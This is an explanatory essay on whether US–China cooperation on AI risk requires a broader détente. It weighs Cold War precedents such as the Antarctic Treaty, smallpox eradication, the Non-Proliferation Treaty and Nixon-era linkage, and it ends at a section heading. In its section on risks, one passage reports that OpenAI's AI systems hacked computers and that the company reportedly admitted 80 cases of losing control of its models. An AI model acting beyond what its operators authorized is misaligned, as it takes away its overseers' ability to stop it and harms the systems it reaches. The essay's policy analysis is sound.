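# Whether AI cooperation between the United States and China requires a broader détente

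## What the question asks

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American AI chips, including chips they rent in data centers outside China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. That same day Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a warm meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and warned Trump about Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

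American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems. Both governments want to win the contest over the technology, and both say it carries dangers neither can handle alone. In May 2026 they agreed to hold government talks on those dangers (the AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue). They still disagree over Taiwan, tariffs and export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to a foreign country, or require a license for it). Can they reach and keep agreements on AI risk despite these disputes, or must relations ease more broadly first?

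### Détente, linkage and compartmentalization

Détente, or a "thaw" in everyday language, is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals on several issues at once. The standard example is the US–Soviet relationship from about 1969 to 1979, when the two governments signed arms treaties, expanded trade and held regular summits within the same few years. A single deal on one subject does not amount to détente.

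Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. In a "chips for safety" deal, for example, the United States would relax its export controls on AI chips in return for China's commitment to stronger AI safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington was right to reject such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. Linkage can also work as a threat, when a government stops talks on one subject to punish something the other side did elsewhere. Raising two subjects in one meeting does not by itself amount to linkage. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the sentence on Taiwan comes straight after the sentence on AI, but Xi attached no condition to either.

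Compartmentalization, the opposite of linkage, means continuing to work on one issue whatever happens on the others. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its chip rules and kept discussing AI safety with China. Compartmentalization works only as long as both governments go along with it, because either can impose linkage on its own. For example, an American decision to keep AI safety separate from chips achieves little if Chinese officials come to the meeting to talk about chips.

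### A scale of AI cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" can mean, from least to most demanding, talks between officials, a channel for discussing incidents, an exchange of testing methods, parallel promises without checks, or limits on what each country builds, which the other can verify through inspections. A bad relationship might rule out the more demanding forms and still allow the others.

Talks take up officials' time, draw some criticism at home, and may reveal a government's worries through the questions it asks. They need very little trust, because either side can walk out, but they can still fail. When the two governments first met on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, so the two sides, as Singer puts it, expected different conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How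 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the same mismatch for letting the discussion drift into politics and trade. They recommend, among other things, that each government send senior officials together with people who know the technology.

An incident channel is a standing line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or misuse. A warning reveals that a model failed or that an attacker got hold of one, and perhaps how, so the sender has to trust the receiver not to exploit the information, and the receiver has to believe the warning is true. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Until they settle that,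 neither government breaks a rule by not reporting an accident.

A state that exchanges testing methods begins to hand over know-how. Before they release a model, developers test whether it will help someone write an attack on a power grid or grow a pathogen, often using a "red team", a group that tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the AI dialogue to cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a good test for a dangerous ability can also show how to bring that ability out. Singer would therefore exclude both the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself raise the risk. Each side has to trust the other to use the remaining methods for defense and to contribute methods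 of its own.

Parallel promises are statements by both governments that each will or will not do something, with no means of checking. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement. Neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's, since each thought the policy sensible anyway. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi added a broader promise that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). How much trust such a promise requires depends on the temptation to break it. A state that never meant to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine gives up almost nothing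 by promising not to. A promise to forgo something useful, such as a faster weapon or a more capable model, requires more trust, because a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats will fall behind without knowing it.

Verified limits are the most demanding form of cooperation. A state gives up some freedom to build or deploy AI systems, and some secrecy, because the other side must be able to see that it complies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, hopes for AI safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and expects too much of it. Verification reduces the need to trust a rival's word, but it requires each side to trust that inspectors will not steal its secrets. Satellites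 can count missile silos without the owner's help, but it is far harder to tell from outside what a data center is computing.

### The risks at issue

The governments have three kinds of danger in view, and they do not give the two countries the same reasons to cooperate.

One danger is misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists who use an AI model to break into banks or make a biological weapon. A model built in either country can do harm in the other, and more easily if its developer lets anyone download it. Most Chinese developers do, and American policy also encourages the practice. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can alter a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. Neither government wants these people to succeed, so the two countries' interests are closest on this danger.

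Accidents and loss of control form another group. An accident may be as simple as faulty code or a mistaken recommendation in a system that runs critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that an AI system acts beyond what its operators authorized and they fail to stop it, at least for a time. In November 2026 California sued the American developer OpenAI over hacking by its AI systems, and the company reportedly admitted to 80 cases of losing control of its models. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) relays both reports, the second from CNBC, and gives no detail on how serious the 80 cases were. A system that breaks into computers over the internet can reach machines in any country, and a government that hears of it late has less time to protect its own networks.

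Military escalation differs from both because the danger comes from the rival. AI that picks targets or interprets sensor data could misclassify an exercise as an attack, or prompt a response before any leader has considered it. Both governments therefore have a strong reason to agree on restraint, but an equally strong reason to doubt each other, because they would have to limit the same systems they might use against each other in a war over Taiwan.

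### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who say that AI cooperation "depends on" better relations may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A thaw is necessary | Agreements appear only during thaws, and lapse when relations sour | A single agreement that two hostile states reached and kept |
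| A thaw is sufficient | Every thaw brings an agreement of the kind in question | A thaw in which the two sides discussed the matter and still reached no such agreement |
| A thaw is helpful | Agreements come more often, go further or last longer in thaws than in comparable periods of hostility | No such difference, or better results under hostility |

One good counterexample is enough to refute either of the first two claims. The claim that a thaw helps is harder to refute and harder to establish, because testing it requires comparing many cases, and history has few. At best, most of the historical evidence can support only this claim. For example, the many treaties of the 1970s show that agreements and détente went together, but not that the treaties would have been impossible without détente.

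Each claim also has to specify which level of cooperation it is about. A thaw could easily be unnecessary for an incident channel but necessary for verified limits, so showing that the channel doesn't need one would not settle whether the limits do. A short thaw may also be enough for the two governments to reach an agreement but not to keep it, since compliance could require years of good relations.

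Whether relations have thawed must also be judged by evidence other than an AI agreement, such as tariffs, arms sales, military encounters and the tone over Taiwan. If the agreement itself counted as proof of a thaw, the claim that a thaw is necessary would be true by definition. By these other measures, 2026 is a mixed case. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a "fragile rapprochement", with three meetings between the leaders in a year and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. But the September summit that launched the AI dialogue left Taiwan and the technology contest unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes. People who think a thaw is necessary can cite the truce, although the chip rules can be cited against them.

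### The problem of common causes

If thaws and agreements tend to occur together, thaws may cause agreements, or something else, most obviously fear, may cause both. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders had reason both to ease tensions generally and to install a direct line between their capitals, and they might have wanted the line even if relations had otherwise stayed as bad as before. Fatigue can also cause both, because two governments worn down by an expensive contest may seek relief in every area at once.

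Both were present in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the revival of AI talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, also credits Mythos with some of the momentum before the May summit. She writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would hold powerful cyber tools while Chinese networks were exposed. None of that required friendlier relations. Another contributor to the forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang, attributes the thaw to both sides losing interest in cutting economic ties after the confrontations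 of spring 2025. If Lee and Wang are both right, the thaw and the AI talks had largely separate causes, and the thaw's main contribution may have been to provide a summit where the talks could be announced.

An agreement can also lead to better relations. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, suggested that the two governments might start with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results build trust.

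Timing helps distinguish these possibilities, but only a little when everything happens within a few months. It is more useful to look at cases in which relations worsen over an unrelated issue while the original reason for cooperating stays the same. AI talks driven by fear of models like Mythos should survive a dispute over tariffs, whereas talks that depend on the trade truce should end when it does. But there are few such cases, and the record overrepresents successes because governments announce the agreements they reach and say less about attempts that fail.

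### The two camps

One camp holds that détente must come first, or at least that no issue can be kept separate from the rest for long. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger took office in 1969 intending to tie arms talks to Soviet conduct elsewhere. Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, similarly told the American climate envoy John Kerry in 2021 that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A government that expects hostility will suspect that a safety proposal is meant to slow it down, and it has little reason to offer cooperation that its rival wants while the rival is restricting its access to chips.

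The other camp holds that the two countries can deal with AI risk on its own. Singer wants narrow talks on extreme risks and considers a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in the AI contest "neither realistic nor desirable". McGuire goes further, and would tighten export controls while still expecting that cooperation on AI safety could continue. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the dialogue, and adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries act in "parallel", each taking precautions for its own reasons. They disagree with McGuire about how much to attempt. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come eventually, they think, but only once the two sides have regained some minimum of trust. This is partly in line with the first camp, but MacCarthy and Schonander expect technical exchanges to build that trust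 without a settlement over Taiwan or trade.

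## US–Soviet cooperation before détente, 1958 to 1968

In the decade before détente began in about 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union closed Antarctica to military activity, helped to wipe out smallpox, and wrote a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. In the same years they quarreled over Berlin, came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and backed opposite sides in Vietnam, which suggests that rivals can cooperate without a thaw. Other attempts at cooperation from about the same time failed, so we can ask what set the successes apart.

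### Antarctica

In the mid-1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but both reserved the right to, and American officials intended to make one. A policy paper in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the question as "not whether to assert a claim but when". The paper recommended waiting until the end of 1958 unless the Soviets claimed territory first. Until then, scientists from both countries were working in Antarctica under the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research program, and an American claim might have disrupted their cooperation.

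Washington eventually sought a treaty instead. The Office of the Historian's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists four conditions for signing: peaceful use only, an effective right of inspection, a freeze on the legal status of claims, and freedom of research. The Americans got all four in the treaty, which twelve governments signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, according to the official text in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961).

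The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, although soldiers may still support research. Under Article IV, which the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) quotes, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim to territory, and no state may make a new one. States could therefore keep their claims or their objections to them without first settling the dispute. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* opens every station to observers at all times and allows aerial observation of the whole continent.

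The Soviet government had refused a very similar form of inspection four years earlier. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviets turned it down two weeks later, according to *Working with the Adversary*, a study by McDonnell (2023) for the American research organization CNA. The same method of inspection would reveal almost no secrets in Antarctica, where flights would photograph ice and research huts, whereas flights over the Soviet Union would have photographed its airfields and missile sites.

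Relations were mostly bad in these years. From 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened, off and on, to cut Western access to Berlin. People who think a thaw is necessary can fairly cite his friendly visit to the United States in September 1959, shortly before the Antarctic Treaty conference. But the United States ratified the treaty in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. The treaty took effect on 23 June 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, less than three weeks after Khrushchev renewed his threat over Berlin at a summit in Vienna. Inspections under the treaty also continued through later crises. Scully's *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* describes American observers' visits to foreign stations in January 1980, a few weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

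The Antarctic Treaty had opponents in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want the Soviets to share in running the continent, and Senator Clair Engle called the treaty a betrayal of American interests, according to Myhre's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*. But neither the armed forces nor any industry had much to lose there. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), a study of the Eisenhower administration's meetings, suggests that the apparent lack of urgency let officials discuss the subject more frankly.

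### Smallpox

The Soviet Union stopped taking part in the World Health Organization (WHO) soon after its founding in 1948 and stayed away for most of a decade. In May 1958 it sent a delegation to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, which was meeting in Minneapolis. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide within ten years and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* connects the Soviet return with Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, which suggests that a limited easing of tensions at least helped bring Zhdanov to the Assembly.

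Zhdanov also had a practical motive. The Soviet Union had stopped the spread of smallpox at home in 1936, but travelers kept bringing it in from Afghanistan and Iran. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, lists 537 Soviet cases between 1950 and 1957. The Assembly approved the plan unanimously in 1959 but gave it hardly any money. Washington preferred its own campaign against malaria and saw smallpox eradication as a Soviet initiative, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study that the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote with US–China cooperation in mind. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year, so the rivalry probably led to more deaths by slowing the start, although many WHO officials also doubted that eradication could work.

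The United States agreed to support smallpox eradication in 1965, the year it sent combat troops to Vietnam. Manela argues that the war contributed to the decision, because President Lyndon Johnson wanted to repair America's image in poorer countries. According to the WHO history, the White House also needed something to announce for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year, and two health officials persuaded Johnson's staff to issue a press release pledging American support.

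Neither superpower was eager to fund smallpox eradication through the WHO. In 1966 the organization's director-general asked for $2.4 million for the first year of an intensified program. The Soviets backed a French proposal for about $1 million, and the Americans proposed $1.4 million. The World Health Assembly rejected both proposals and approved the full sum with two votes more than it needed. This was still a good bargain for the Americans, whose share was about $800,000. Estimates at the time put their spending on routine smallpox vaccination at $20 million a year.

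The intensified program began in January 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. The director-general had insisted on an American so that the United States, not the WHO, would take the blame if it failed, according to the World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016). Soviet officials objected at first but later told Henderson that they had checked him out and trusted him.

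The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979 and the United States more than 190 million, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history. CSIS counts more than 100 American technical staff. The United States contributed about $25 million from 1967 to 1979 and the Soviet Union $8.8 million, out of about $98 million in international spending. These sums understate the Soviet share because the accounts valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, when it cost an industrialized country $30 to $40 to make. At that cost, all the Soviet doses since 1958 would have been worth $42 million to $56 million.

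The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Henderson co-wrote the official history, and Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) argue in *Re-assessing the Foundations* that the standard account gives too much weight to the years after 1967. Their argument has some support in the official history, which records that five large countries in eastern Asia, including China, eliminated the disease between 1959 and 1964.

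CSIS attributes the cooperation to the WHO's role as a go-between, each government's self-interest, and the freedom that politicians gave the health experts. It also helped that WHO laboratories could easily test a batch of vaccine without learning anything of military use. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts. Détente may also have helped, because most of the fieldwork took place in the 1970s, but both governments had committed themselves to the effort before détente began.

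### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The treaty dealt with the weapons at the center of the Cold War. The nuclear powers promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to pursue disarmament in good faith. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology in return.

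McDonnell calls the treaty "a conspiracy of sorts", in which the two strongest nuclear powers denied the bomb to everyone else, including their own allies. The Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The Americans worried most about China, which tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and about the countries that might follow. US intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the bomb.

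A dispute over NATO held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two years. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give its allies a share in nuclear defense. Moscow saw it as a way to bring West Germany closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. The first American draft of the treaty would have banned only transfers of weapons to the "national" control of a non-nuclear state, which left room for transfers to a group of states. The Soviet draft would have banned non-nuclear states from any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

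McDonnell traces how the two sides resolved this. Johnson had privately lost interest in the fleet by the end of 1964, but he had nothing else to offer the allies. In 1965 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a committee in which the allies' defense ministers could discuss nuclear planning, which would give them a say without giving them ships. That October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the planned NATO force was the main obstacle. He spoke of preventing the "further spread" of nuclear weapons, a hint that Moscow might tolerate the American weapons already in West Germany. The Soviets denounced McNamara's committee at first, then accepted it within about six months.

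In May 1966 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, recommended a formula that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a NATO force. Washington dropped its plan for the fleet that autumn, and by the end of the year the two governments had a text for Article I that hardly changed before the signing. *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025), from the Russian research organization PIR Center, calls the result a "double compromise" because the American position was itself a compromise with the allies. The Soviets still believed that the weapons in Europe violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but they kept their criticism quiet. As in Antarctica, the two sides did not settle their legal disagreement but agreed on what neither would do next.

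This cooperation took place during the Vietnam War. The US State Department's Office of the Historian describes relations as deteriorating in 1965 and then approaching a freeze on the Soviet side for much of the next two years. In his last two years in office, Johnson also pressed for an agreement on strategic arms, the long-range nuclear weapons that the superpowers aimed at each other. Soviet leaders delayed it by linking it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, yet they kept negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was probably because they wanted a treaty that would bind West Germany and thought the Americans wanted strategic arms talks more than they did. So a government may compartmentalize one issue while linking another to wider disputes, depending on which side needs the deal.

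### Czechoslovakia

On the night of 20 August 1968, seven weeks after the signing, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms. Johnson had planned to announce strategic arms talks the next day, according to CAFE's *A Shattering Moment*. He canceled a summit with the Soviet leadership but took no other significant action. Fred Frommer, writing for History.com, attributes this restraint partly to fear of nuclear war and partly to hope that the Soviets would help with peace talks on Vietnam.

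The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also delayed. Senate leaders feared that anger over the invasion of Czechoslovakia would keep it from winning the necessary two-thirds majority, and they tried to put off the vote until after the November 1968 election. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told reporters that ratification was vital to American interests, but the Senate did not give its consent until March 1969, after Richard Nixon had become president.

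The invasion therefore delayed one project by about seven months and the other by more than a year, but ended neither. Historians disagree over how much else it changed. In *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, Mastny considers it a turning point in the strategic contest and rejects the quip that it was merely "an accident on the road to détente". If he is right, the treaty survived a more serious disruption than the quip suggests.

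### What the successes had in common

McDonnell compares the deal over NATO with Open Skies and the 1958–1961 pause in nuclear testing. He concludes that great powers cooperate on nuclear risks more readily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. These three cases cannot prove his conclusion, because he drew it from them, but cooperation on Antarctica and smallpox, which he did not include, mostly fits it.

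The pause in nuclear testing is the most instructive failure. When it began, American officials believed that seismic sensors could detect secret explosions. By January 1959, results from their own last tests suggested that explosions were easier to hide than they had thought, so they wanted many inspections on Soviet soil. In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev refused to allow more than three a year. The Soviets resumed testing on 1 September, ten weeks after the Antarctic Treaty took effect. Relations were bad throughout that summer, so they cannot by themselves explain why the treaty took effect while the testing pause collapsed. Antarctica was easier to inspect and mattered less to either side's defense.

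Opponents at home also had more at stake over testing. The doubters in Washington were mostly in the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, which both had an interest in further tests. Support for the NATO fleet came mainly from a State Department group that hoped it would help unite Europe. Smallpox eradication even benefited American companies, because American aid rules required the program to buy American equipment.

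McDonnell's condition about gains is somewhat too strict. Both superpowers wanted credit for eradicating smallpox, and Manela argues that their competition for influence in poorer countries helped produce the cooperation. Competing for prestige did no harm because neither side became less secure when the other vaccinated more people.

### How hostile was the relationship?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence against the need for a thaw than it looks. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1967 they signed a treaty on outer space and held a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. *The Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia and Détente* refers to a détente "supposedly achieved" before 1968, which the invasion exposed as an illusion. Relations were close to a freeze over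 Vietnam, so there was hardly a general easing in these years, but they were milder than 1961. Fear after the Cuban crisis may have encouraged the milder tone as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Antarctic Treaty is a better counterexample. It set limits that each side could verify by on-site inspection, it took effect during a crisis over Berlin, and both governments kept to it through the Cuban missile crisis and afterward. Verified limits therefore do not inherently require détente. But neither country had claimed territory in Antarctica, and each gave up only the option of doing so, so the case is weak evidence about whether hostile states could agree to limit something they badly want.

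### Which of these conditions AI meets

Misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists is the AI problem most like nuclear proliferation, since both governments would be among the targets. In the 1960s, however, the losers from an agreement were mostly foreign countries, such as West Germany and Japan, which gave up the option of a bomb. Rules against the spread of dangerous AI models would hurt domestic companies, because many of those that let anyone download their models are Chinese or American.

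Of these conditions, advanced AI most clearly fails the one requiring low military value. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's, and each government will consider how any limit affects its relative position. Freezing AI capabilities at their present level would also favor whichever country is ahead. McDonnell argues that the testing pause likewise favored the Americans, who had better weapons, and he is puzzled that the Soviets proposed it.

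Countries can more easily promise to give up something that nobody has built yet. The NATO fleet was still only a plan when the United States gave it up. The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons is a similar concession, but it is harder to verify. The Soviets would have noticed a fleet of warships, while no one outside a command center can see whether software has taken over a decision.

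Sharing AI safety methods is partly like sharing smallpox vaccine. The vaccine protected the recipient without exposing the donor, but not every test for dangerous AI abilities can be shared that safely. The WHO also checked the quality of the vaccine each side supplied, while the AI dialogue is bilateral and has no outside body to do this.

Limits on training powerful models look much more like the test ban than like the Antarctic Treaty. Inspections would again put secrets at risk, and confidence in them could fade as the technology changes. For example, if developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with far fewer chips, a system that relied on counting chips would fail for much the same reason the seismic sensors did.

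## Détente and linkage, 1969 to 1975

In January 1969 Richard Nixon inherited the strategic arms talks that Lyndon Johnson had put off after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He delayed them further, partly to review American strategy and partly as a bargaining tactic. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East, and they thought Moscow wanted arms talks badly enough to give it.

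### The letter of February 1969

Nixon set out the policy on 4 February in a letter to his secretary of state, William Rogers, published in the State Department's document collection *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*. He wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". The Johnson administration had tried to protect areas of agreement with Moscow from quarrels elsewhere. Nixon accepted this for practical matters such as scientific exchanges but not for the major issues. He feared that Soviet leaders would use arms talks to relieve pressure over their conduct elsewhere, and he noted that disarmament talks had followed within months of their invasion of Hungary in 1956. He therefore wanted the date of the arms talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris peace talks on Vietnam, and he wanted Washington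 to leave open in public the possibility that no arms talks would take place.

At a National Security Council meeting ten days earlier, Nixon had called arms talks "the carrot" for getting Soviet help with North Vietnam. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, advised against asking for political concessions first because he thought the demand might backfire. The Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington had already warned that his government reacted badly to any hint of "blackmail", though he expected it to accept simultaneous talks on arms, Vietnam, Europe and the Middle East.

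Nixon was much milder when he met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on 17 February. He said he was not making agreement on one issue conditional on settling others, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. For example, he said, a crisis in Berlin would make it harder to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through the Senate. This was closer to a forecast than a threat, because Nixon favored the treaty and was describing how senators would react. Dobrynin broadly agreed that the issues were connected but thought it unwise to begin with the hardest problems.

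### What linkage obtained

Kissinger made the most explicit attempt at linkage that April. He wanted to send Cyrus Vance, a former negotiator at the Paris talks, to Moscow to discuss strategic arms and meet secretly with a North Vietnamese representative. On 14 April he read Dobrynin points that Nixon had initialed. He told him that a settlement in Vietnam was "the key to everything" and that Moscow could expect progress on many other matters if one came within about two months. Nixon had added by hand that he was willing to discuss a broad relaxation of trade restrictions.

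Dobrynin asked whether the United States would refuse arms talks and stop discussing the Middle East unless the Vietnam War ended. Kissinger answered that it would keep talking but might take measures that would complicate the situation. He was hinting at escalation, but he declined to make the threat that linkage seemed to require. Dobrynin said that Moscow would never threaten to cut off Hanoi's supplies, because China was already accusing it of betraying a fellow communist state. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he never got a reply about the Vance mission. The arms talks opened in November 1969 without a settlement in Vietnam.

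Within a year Moscow was using the same tactic. After the invasion of Cambodia in spring 1970 damaged Nixon's popularity, he wanted a summit, and Kissinger asked Dobrynin whether one was possible. Dobrynin raised the Middle East, Southeast Asia, arms control and a conference on European security in reply. Kissinger took these as the Soviet conditions for a summit, and later wrote that "they were playing our game of 1969", according to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history for officials. Linkage favors the side that can wait longer, and by 1970 Nixon was in more of a hurry than Moscow.

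Linkage had more success in 1971. That January Kissinger proposed making an agreement on Western access to West Berlin depend on progress in the arms talks, and the arms talks depend on the Soviet Union's willingness to freeze its build-up of offensive missiles. Moscow had wanted to conclude a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, before dealing with offensive weapons. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would conclude agreements on both kinds of weapon together. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* lists a September agreement on access to Berlin among that year's results.

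He cannot claim all the credit for the Berlin agreement. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 that accepted Europe's postwar borders, but it refused to ratify the treaty until the four occupying powers reached a satisfactory agreement on the city. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, badly wanted the treaty ratified, so he had reason to settle the Berlin question regardless of what Washington did about missiles.

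China also gave Brezhnev a reason to negotiate. Kissinger visited Beijing secretly in July 1971, and Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow the next month. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that Moscow by then wanted it at least as much as Washington did. He attributed this to the American opening to China and to a hope that arms limits would cut spending while Soviet technology caught up. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, agreed about China but observed that Soviet arms spending never leveled off.

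### The mining of Haiphong

At the end of March 1972, less than two months before the summit, North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, joked that Nixon's linkage that spring made a model of DNA look simple.

Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow on 20 April with orders to discuss nothing else if the talks on Vietnam went badly. They went badly, but he discussed arms control anyway and came home with Soviet acceptance of a five-year freeze on offensive missiles, including those on submarines. Nixon was angry but accepted the results. Kissinger had compartmentalized arms control, the main issue of the summit, against the orders of a president who wanted linkage. He had also told Brezhnev that Hanoi's offensive threatened the summit. After ten hours of talks on Vietnam, according to the memoir extracts in Time's *White House Years*, he concluded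 that the United States could go quite far before Moscow would put the meeting at risk.

On 30 April Nixon wrote to Kissinger that he would cancel the summit unless the situation in Vietnam improved substantially by 15 May or the Soviets promised to help end the war. The memorandum is in *Summit in the Balance*, a chapter of the State Department's documents on the period. By early May Kissinger had come to expect that heavier bombing would make Moscow cancel, and he suggested that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. Treasury Secretary John Connally talked both men out of it, arguing that whoever canceled would take the blame.

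Nixon announced on 8 May that he was resuming the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong and mining Haiphong harbor, through which most Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam. The National Security Archive notes that Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had expected Nixon to avoid major military action because he needed a successful summit. The US government had likewise expected the summit to restrain the Soviet Union.

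Moscow's public statement on 11 May committed it to nothing. That same day Nixon received the Soviet foreign trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev. When reporters asked about the summit, Patolichev replied, "Was there any doubt?" The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972) indicates that there probably was. Its analysts thought that opponents of détente had pressed Brezhnev hard and that the dispute came to a head around 15 May. On 17 May the West German parliament approved the treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, which strengthened Brezhnev's position. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed his policy on 19 May, and his leading critic, the Ukrainian party chief Petro Shelest, soon lost his post.

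Shevchenko gave a different account, in which Soviet leaders never seriously considered canceling the summit. He had worked on the preparations, while the CIA's analysts were inferring private arguments from press articles, travel schedules and public appearances. But the analysts were writing that same month, and Shevchenko was looking back after his defection. In both accounts, preparations never stopped.

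Washington was also helping Brezhnev with the German treaties, and its offer of help still stood after the mining of Haiphong. In late April Kissinger asked Dobrynin whether a White House message to the West German opposition would help or would only provoke an early vote that the government might lose. On 9 May, the day after Nixon announced the mining, Kissinger told Dobrynin that he expected ratification by the next evening. It came a week later than he expected.

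Nixon reached Moscow on 22 May. Four days later he and Brezhnev signed the two agreements known together as SALT I. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two sites for missile defenses. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that neither country could combine them to defend a whole region. *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that the other agreement froze certain offensive forces for five years. The two governments also signed agreements on space, health, the environment, science and incidents at sea.

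### Whether linkage produced the treaties

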